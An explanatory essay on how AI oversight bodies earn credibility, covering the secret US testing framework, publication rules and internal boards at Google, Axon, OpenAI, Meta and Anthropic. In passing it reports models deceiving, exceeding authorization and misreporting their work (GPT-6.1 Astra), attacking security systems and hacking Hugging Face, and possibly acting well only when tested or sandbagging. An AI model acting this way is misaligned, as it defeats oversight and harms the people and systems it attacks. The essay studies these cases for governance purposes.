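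Maor warns researchers that an agency may be silent because politicians want it to be. CAISI's silence on American models is therefore not evidence of confidence. Outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing alarming in them or something very alarming.

### The unpublished testing framework

The administration has been just as secretive about its rules for testing. The June order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The White House also wouldn't publish the framework itself, although it was unclassified.

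OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials generally kept smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. Eight days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations from the left and right wrote to President Trump. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some details, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could encourage regulatory capture. CBS News (2026) reported the next day that the framework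 was still unpublished.

By mid-September the lawsuit had led the government to hand over 132 pages of records, though Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides also reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents despite it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

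### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some of this secrecy is justified. Developers who know the exact questions in a hacking test can train a model to pass it, and a detailed description of a successful attack might help a criminal repeat it. Developers would also share less with a testing body that published their trade secrets.

These reasons don't justify withholding basic facts such as which models the framework applies to, who decides, how long they have and how a company can object. They also don't justify hiding a rule from smaller developers when three of their largest competitors have read it in draft.

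The thresholds are a harder case. If the government publishes them, a developer might build a model that falls just short of them, or make a model do badly in the tests on purpose. If the government keeps them secret, nobody outside can check that it treats similar models alike. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the capability that matters, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help, and keep the individual tasks secret. AISI does something similar in its report on downloadable models, where it names the models it tested, explains why it chose them and describes its tests in general terms.

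Secrecy damages a testing body's reputation most among the specialists who would otherwise vouch for it. They can't check or adopt methods they haven't seen, so the body has little chance of shaping how the field thinks. Secrecy also makes hiring harder. Engineers who accept a government salary often hope to publish, and some will leave if their best work stays unpublished.

A body that keeps quiet also gets no credit when it is right. If CAISI persuaded a developer to fix a dangerous flaw this autumn, only the developer is free to tell the public, and it has a strong incentive to present the fix as its own idea.

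### When the developer announces the finding

A developer might write in a launch announcement that "government experts tested the model and found no unacceptable risk" when the experts had only three days with an earlier version and could not test it with the safeguards off. The experts' institute then has to either contradict a company it relies on for access or say nothing and let readers assume it agrees.

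The order of announcements matters even when the developer is candid. OpenAI had already rated its Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability when the British institute published its results from Zero Energy. The institute therefore seemed to be confirming OpenAI's rating, although its staff had run their own experiment.

Before testing starts, the institute and the developer could agree on the form of a joint statement, with blanks for the version tested, the dates, the level of access, the tests and the main risks that nobody had time to examine. A developer that mentioned the tests in public would have to publish the whole statement. The institute alone should write the findings, because a developer that can negotiate their wording can delay them until after the launch. The institute should also keep the right to correct a misleading claim on the same day.

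This arrangement depends on developers wanting the institute's name in their announcements. A developer that doesn't care can test its model elsewhere, unless the law requires otherwise.

### Publication rules and dissents

A fixed publication rule makes it harder to suppress a report or to time its release for political effect, as Kefauver's subcommittee did with its leak. An institute could publish a summary of every completed evaluation within 30 days of the model's release, whatever the findings. It could withhold details of an unrepaired flaw for up to 90 days, a period that security researchers commonly give software companies. A named official would have to give a written reason for any longer delay.

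The institute should also publish how many evaluations it has withheld. If a testing centre announced that it had completed 12 evaluations and published three, readers would know that results existed for nine other models, though not what they were. They could also ask why all three published reports concerned Chinese models.

An institute's own rule would not have protected CAISI, because the officials who stopped its reports could have suspended the rule too. If Congress wrote the rule into law, officials who wanted to hide a report would have to use one of the exceptions or openly break the law.

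Publishing dissents makes unanimous findings more credible, because readers know that anyone who disagreed could have said so. NTSB members can attach a dissenting statement to a final report, and the FDA released memos in which its own staff objected to the approval of Exondys. But a published dissent also gives a company's lawyers something to quote on appeal, and the chance to publish one can tempt officials to write for their political allies.

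Dissents would be most useful on technical findings about AI models. If two of eight evaluators suspect that a model behaved well only because it recognized the test, a hospital deciding whether to use the model should know that. The majority could publish a short reply, so that readers don't mistake a minority view for the body's finding.

### When the account outruns the facts

A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, told New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe. In 2003 the agency's inspector general found that the agency did not have enough data at the time to say so. White House officials had also persuaded the agency to add reassuring statements to its press releases and delete cautious ones. Many people had believed the agency because they thought it knew about air pollution.

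An oversight body that claims more than it knows risks its reputation, even though any one exaggeration will probably go unnoticed. If an institute overstates ten findings and each overstatement has an independent 10% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. People who learn of one exaggeration will doubt the accurate reports as well. An AI institute runs a higher risk than most, because the developer's engineers usually know enough to recognize an overstatement and may be glad to expose it.

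An institute that calls a model safe without the evidence might get caught. Even if it never does, patients face a risk that nobody told them about if a hospital relies on that claim.

A public account fails the ethical test if people who trusted it would feel misled when they later read the whole file. An institute can check for this before publication by giving the file and the draft announcement to someone who worked on neither. That person would mark every sentence that readers would take to mean more than the evidence supports, and the institute would rewrite the marked sentences.

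Kelsey's story has mostly held up. Carpenter has since made public the leak and its purpose, but the story's central claim, that Kelsey kept the drug off the market, still stands.

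## Internal review boards at AI companies

An internal review board judges the company that appoints it, pays it and can usually dissolve it. A regulator that angers a developer can look to courts or legislators for support, but an internal board depends mostly on people with a stake in the company's success. Executives control what information the board sees. Staff can refuse to build a product the board has condemned, or side with the executives against the board. Investors and commercial partners can threaten to take their money elsewhere. Outside regulators could be the board's best allies, but many boards have no formal contact with them.

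These boards differ in how much power the company has given them:

- An advisory board gives opinions, which the company can reject.
- A vetoing board can stop a particular decision, such as the release of a model, but does not run the company.
- A governing board has final authority over the company and can dismiss its chief executive.

Formal power is a poor guide to whether a board's rulings stick. Axon's advisory board kept face recognition out of police cameras for years, while OpenAI's governing board lost control of the company within five days of firing the chief executive.

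### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people who would meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI work. The council could not block anything. One member was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google cancelled the council before it had met.

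People judged the council by its members because it had no decisions they could assess. Google presumably hoped that James would reassure conservatives, but many employees took the appointment as a sign that the council would not protect the people they cared about. The council lost its moral reputation with staff before it could build any other kind of reputation. Google could have consulted employees about the members first, though no selection procedure would have settled such a deep political disagreement.

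Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up its AI ethics board in 2018. A year later the board advised against putting face recognition in the cameras, partly because the technology made more mistakes with some ethnic groups than others. Axon agreed, and stuck to that decision until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face recognition. Six years is a long time for a technology company to follow such advice, though the technology's doubtful accuracy probably made it easier to follow at first.

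The board's next big refusal went worse. Axon wanted to let a few police forces try drones armed with Tasers, and in May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop Taser drones for schools, which went far beyond the trial the board had rejected. The board objected in public, and on 5 June Smith paused the project. The next day nine of the 12 members announced they were resigning.

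The resigning members wrote that they had lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner. Smith said it was unfortunate that they had left before the company could answer their questions. The threat of resignations probably helped to stop the project, but many other people were criticizing it too. Resigning is also a form of pressure that members can use only once. Axon later set up a new advisory council and could choose its members knowing what the previous ones had done.

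Smith announced a different, larger project that the board had not had a proper chance to review, which was not exactly overruling it. Executives can easily avoid a board this way if it waits for them to bring it questions.

### How OpenAI's board lost

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity. A majority of the six directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's consent. On 17 November four of them dismissed Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but giving no examples.

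Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. Within three days it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. By 22 November Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

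No judge or official reversed the decision. The directors had complete legal power over the company but could not make its employees stay, and little of the company would have remained if they had left.

The board first lost its procedural reputation with staff, because the directors would not tell them what Altman had done. Its performative reputation was also weak, because most employees had never seen the board handle anything difficult. In their letter, employees told the directors that "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They also accused the directors of having said that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Whatever the directors meant, this hurt their moral reputation with people who thought their own work served that mission.

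Money is a simpler explanation, and it must explain many of the signatures. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Microsoft's offer made leaving much less risky. But money does not explain the behaviour of Emmett Shear, whom the board had appointed as interim chief executive. Shear had no comparable financial interest in Altman's return, yet Bloomberg reported at the time that he told people he would not stay unless the directors gave him their reasons in writing.

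The directors had reasons for removing Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever later testified in a lawsuit that he had prepared a 52-page memo for the outside directors, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Sutskever also called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, a law firm's review blamed a breakdown of trust and found that the directors had acted in good faith, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

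The directors had already lost by the time anyone outside could weigh their case. Publishing the evidence might not have saved the decision, since employees would still have had shares to sell, but it would have given some of them, and Microsoft, a reason to hesitate. The directors could also have started with a smaller step, such as commissioning the law firm's review before the dismissal.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can decide

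Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given its outside Oversight Board more secure independence than Google or Axon gave their boards. The Oversight Board began hearing cases in 2020. Most cases concern decisions to remove or keep a post rather than AI safety, but no other technology company's board has such a long public record of rulings.

Meta funds the board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta cannot take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, but it can decline to add more when the money runs out. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and Meta cannot dismiss them for their decisions.

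The board can overrule Meta on individual posts, and Meta must carry out the ruling within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, but Meta only has to reply. This limits the burden a ruling can place on the company. By the end of 2021, users had sent more than a million appeals. The board decided 20 cases that year and overturned Meta in 14. Restoring or removing a handful of posts is almost no burden for Meta, so the model of the decision to defy would predict its compliance even if the board had a mediocre reputation.

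Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it can reject the board's recommendations. In January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened political opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left it up, arguing that the public had an interest in seeing it. In June the board ordered Meta to take the video down and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

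The board's figures on its recommendations look better. In December 2025 it reported that Meta had implemented or made progress on about three-quarters of its more than 300 recommendations. Like the NTSB's acceptance rate, this figure depends heavily on how responses are counted. "Progress" can mean a promise that Meta has not finished carrying out, and a clearer explanation in a user's notification counts as much as a change that costs Meta millions. But the board does check Meta's claims, and it separates changes that outsiders can confirm from those for which it has only the company's word. Few internal boards publish anything that would let the public check such claims.

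### Donald Trump's suspension and the changes of 2025

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and then asked the board to review the decision. In May the board upheld the suspension but not its indefinite length, because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that its rules allowed. It wrote that Facebook had applied "a vague, standardless penalty" and was trying to avoid its responsibilities by referring the case to the board.

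In June Facebook set the suspension at two years and published rules for how it would treat public figures during unrest. It restored Trump's accounts in early 2023. The ruling was probably the board's most effective, because it made the company decide openly and write down a standard. But it did not protect Meta from later pressure. In January 2025 Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension the board had upheld.

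The Trump case also showed how much the board relied on Facebook for information. Facebook declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions. It also told the board little about "cross-check", a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Facebook could remove them. After The Wall Street Journal used leaked documents to reveal the scale of the system, the board said Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming". The board's later report on cross-check led to some changes, but the board would have known much less about the system without the leak.

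On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board could not veto either change, because its binding power covers only particular posts. Its first statement welcomed the decision to revise fact-checking, but in April the board wrote in a set of rulings that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and asked the company to assess their effects on human rights.

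These changes affected far more people than any ruling on a single post could. Meta had built a strong appeals system for small decisions but kept the large ones for itself. An AI company could do the same by letting a board decide whether a chatbot may answer a particular kind of question, while executives alone decide whether to release a model that can attack computer networks.

### Does an expert panel look more legitimate?

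In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly varied who had supposedly made each one: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. People rated expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but their ratings depended more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who had made it.

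The experiment gives companies some reason to set up expert boards, but an expert panel will not persuade many people to accept a decision they hate. The participants also rated a short description of a panel rather than Meta's actual board, whose members and funding they might have trusted more or less, and they had nothing to lose from the decisions. An engineer whose shares fall in value when a board delays a model has a much stronger reason to call the board illegitimate.

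### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September it turned the committee into an independent board committee with authority to delay releases, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, and Altman left the committee.

The committee gained firmer support in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to decide whether to oppose the plan. OpenAI promised them that the committee would remain part of the nonprofit and could halt a release, and that its chair would not sit on the for-profit company's board. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends that board's meetings as an observer. These promises give the two attorneys general grounds to object if OpenAI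 weakens the committee. Neither Axon's board nor Google's council had such backing.

Little is known about how the committee has used its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

In the best-known refusal at an AI company, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done. The company had also found high levels of deception, according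 to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

Jain explained the decision, but OpenAI has not publicly said who made it. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), which draws on reports by The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, names no committee. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) refers only to OpenAI's "seemingly unilateral decision". Under the 2025 version of the company's safety framework, a group of staff advises on such questions, executives decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. Executives therefore most likely shelved the model on their safety staff's advice. The committee may have approved the decision, insisted on it or only heard about it afterwards.

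The same is true of OpenAI's earlier pauses. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, the company stopped some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). *Path to Astra* explains in detail why the company considered GPT-6 Astra safe enough to release but never mentions the committee. Altman himself defended the August pause in public.

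If the committee was responsible for any of these decisions, OpenAI has withheld the best evidence of the committee's independence by not saying so. Otherwise, nobody outside the company has yet seen whether the committee can stop a release that executives want.

The public also learned of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper. According to Ray, OpenAI confirmed it only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. The company might have announced the refusal anyway, but a refusal that becomes public only through a leak does little to build a board's reputation.

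The refusal has held so far, since OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra and instead released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Jackson reports that OpenAI had planned to keep using the same base model for later versions while it worked on the faults. Reusing the model is not necessarily evasion, because a refusal is supposed to make the company fix the product. But outsiders need to know whether the new version passed the tests the old one failed, and whether anyone lowered the passing mark in between.

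GPT-6 Astra shows why internal review boards should not rely only on what the company tells them. In OpenAI's tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding security systems in 56% of runs instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-6 Astra never did, and OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date". But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. Both results can be right, because the tests differed. A board that had seen only OpenAI's results would have had much less reason to worry about the model.

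OpenAI has since let in outsiders who could narrow this gap. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors would help the committee most if they could report to it directly, so that executives could not soften a finding before the directors saw it.

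### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to change who governs the company rather than set up a separate panel to review its models. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Anthropic designed the trust so that it could eventually choose a majority of the board. The directors they have chosen include Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

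The trust's power over any particular model is indirect. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and tell the board and the trust before going ahead. A trustee who disagreed could complain, and the trust could later choose different directors. This is slower than a veto, but it may still influence executives, who know that the trustees help decide whom they answer to.

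A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can also alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this in 2023 as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, which is reasonable for an untested design. But it also makes the trust safest when its decisions don't cost shareholders much. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for stock-market listings, which could bring in owners who care less about the original arrangement.

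So far, there seems to be no publicly known case in which Anthropic's trust said no. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that legal control over the directors may not be enough in a real conflict. Anthropic's staff would also need to believe that the trustees understood the company and had good reasons for their decision.

### Why research ethics committees can say no

Universities and hospitals also pay committees to judge research done at their own institutions, yet researchers routinely obey these committees. An American university that takes federal money for research on people must have an ethics committee review each study, except some low-risk kinds. The committee needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the university. The university's leaders can stop a study the committee approved but cannot approve one it rejected.

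The government can punish a university for ignoring these rules. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Federal officials found serious failings in how the university's committees reviewed research, and suspended nearly all its federally funded studies on people. Hopkins was receiving about $300 million a year in federal research money. Many studies resumed soon afterwards, but every other university could see that a weak committee might get its research suspended.

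Many medical journals also will not publish a study without ethical approval. A researcher who disobeys the committee can lose funding, a job and the chance to publish. The committee needs much less personal prestige than OpenAI's directors did, because a dean who dislikes its ruling cannot lawfully bypass it.

Hospital committees that advise on individual patients are a useful comparison for internal review boards. In most of the United States, doctors and families can reject the committee's advice. In Texas, though, if the committee agrees, a doctor who follows a set procedure is legally protected when ending treatment against a family's wishes. Committee members in a neighbouring state may be just as wise, but their opinion has less effect.

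A committee whose rulings have legal force can still be careless. The committee at Hopkins had approved the study that killed Roche. In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, invented a surgical gel and a doctor to test it. They sent the plan to three commercial ethics committees, which charge researchers for reviews. Two rejected it, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. Coast closed soon after the investigators made the approval public. Researchers who could choose their committee had a reason to pick a lenient one, much as AI developers do when they choose their own evaluators.

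No law gives an AI company's safety board comparable support. A legislature could provide it by requiring developers of the most capable models to have such a board and forbidding executives to release a model it has rejected. A regulator would then need to inspect the boards, as federal officials do with universities, because developers would otherwise fill them with people who seldom reject a model.

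### Do the boards lend credit without restraining anyone?

Critics call some of these boards "ethics washing", meaning a company uses them to look responsible while doing what it would have done anyway. Much of the record supports the charge. Google publicized the launch of a council that never met. Axon could point to its ethics board for four years, until its chief executive announced a product far beyond what the board had been willing to test. Meta let its board decide individual cases but made its largest policy changes without it.

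Companies have turned down business on ethical grounds. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, said that the company had cut off "significant sales" because of advice from its AI ethics committee. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud division had refused to build a system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. These refusals are hard to assess, because Microsoft did not identify the lost customers and one contract matters little to Google.

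The GPT-6.1 Astra decision hurt OpenAI more. OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson describes users promising to switch to Anthropic and investors reacting badly to talk of safety problems. In August, OpenAI had paused some work days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios. If OpenAI had only wanted good publicity, it could have found a less damaging way to get it.

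But while these costly refusals are evidence that companies sometimes restrain themselves, they don't show that the boards were responsible. OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) places the August delay after a series of incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face. Another escape could have brought lawsuits and new laws. Axon's decision on face recognition is the clearest example here of a company following its board on an important product, though Axon may have had its own doubts.

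The charge is therefore too broad if it means that companies never give anything up, but it is mostly right about the boards, which have very rarely stopped important decisions against executives' wishes. Jackson concludes that governments should decide whether such models are safe enough to release. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. An internal board would still be useful under such a system because it can see a model months before any regulator.

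### What a record of refusals can prove

Outsiders can learn a lot about a board's independence from its refusals if it publishes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent board would reject 10% of the models it reviews and one that defers to the company would reject 1%. Before seeing any decisions, an insurer thinks a new board is equally likely to be either.

| Refusals in the first 20 reviews | Chance that the board is independent |
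|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| One | 62% |
| Two | 95% |

A good board might reject few models if the company drops its worst ones before the board sees them, which is a reason to count models withdrawn during a review along with rejections. A company could also stage a refusal by submitting a model it never meant to sell, so an insurer should give more weight to a refusal that delayed an announced product than to a refusal of a model nobody outside the company had heard of.

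A board whose decisions stay secret remains at 50% in this example, however brave it is in private.

### Giving a board some protection

The cases suggest a few protections, most of which a company could adopt without a new law. Members should have fixed terms of several years, and the company should be able to remove them only for misconduct. Someone other than the chief executive should choose their successors. Anthropic's trustees already choose their own successors, though their one-year terms give them little time to recover from an unpopular decision.

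The board also needs its own funding, paid in advance. The trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board is a good model for this, but an AI board would need to spend more of its budget on engineers and computing power. Without them, it can only read the test results that executives send it. A board with five evaluators of its own could repeat the two or three tests that matter most to a release and look for what the company's staff missed.

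Executives should not decide which questions reach the board. The company could commit in advance to send it every model that crosses a published capability threshold, every change to the safety policy, and every product that differs materially from one the board has rejected. The last rule would have covered Axon's school drones.

When the board refuses, it should give staff its reasons the same day and publish a redacted version. Before dismissing a chief executive, a governing board should prepare the same kind of explanation, choose a successor who has seen the evidence, and speak to the partners whose support the company needs. The board may have to keep its plan secret until the vote, since an executive who hears of it can organize against it, but secrecy becomes harmful once employees have to choose a side.

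Ignoring the board would be riskier for the company if the board reported directly to a regulator. When an American research ethics committee suspends a study, the university's federal funders must be told, so the university can't hide the decision from them. An AI board could likewise send each refusal, and any decision to override it, to the EU AI Office or a state attorney general within 48 hours. Members would need legal protection to make these reports. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain employees who report serious risks, but outside advisers and directors are generally not employees.

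Executives may tell an internal review board less if they expect it to pass everything on to the government. Requiring the board to report only refusals, overrides and withheld evidence would leave room for frank discussion before a decision. It would also give members a modest threat, short of resigning, to use when executives delay giving them a test result.
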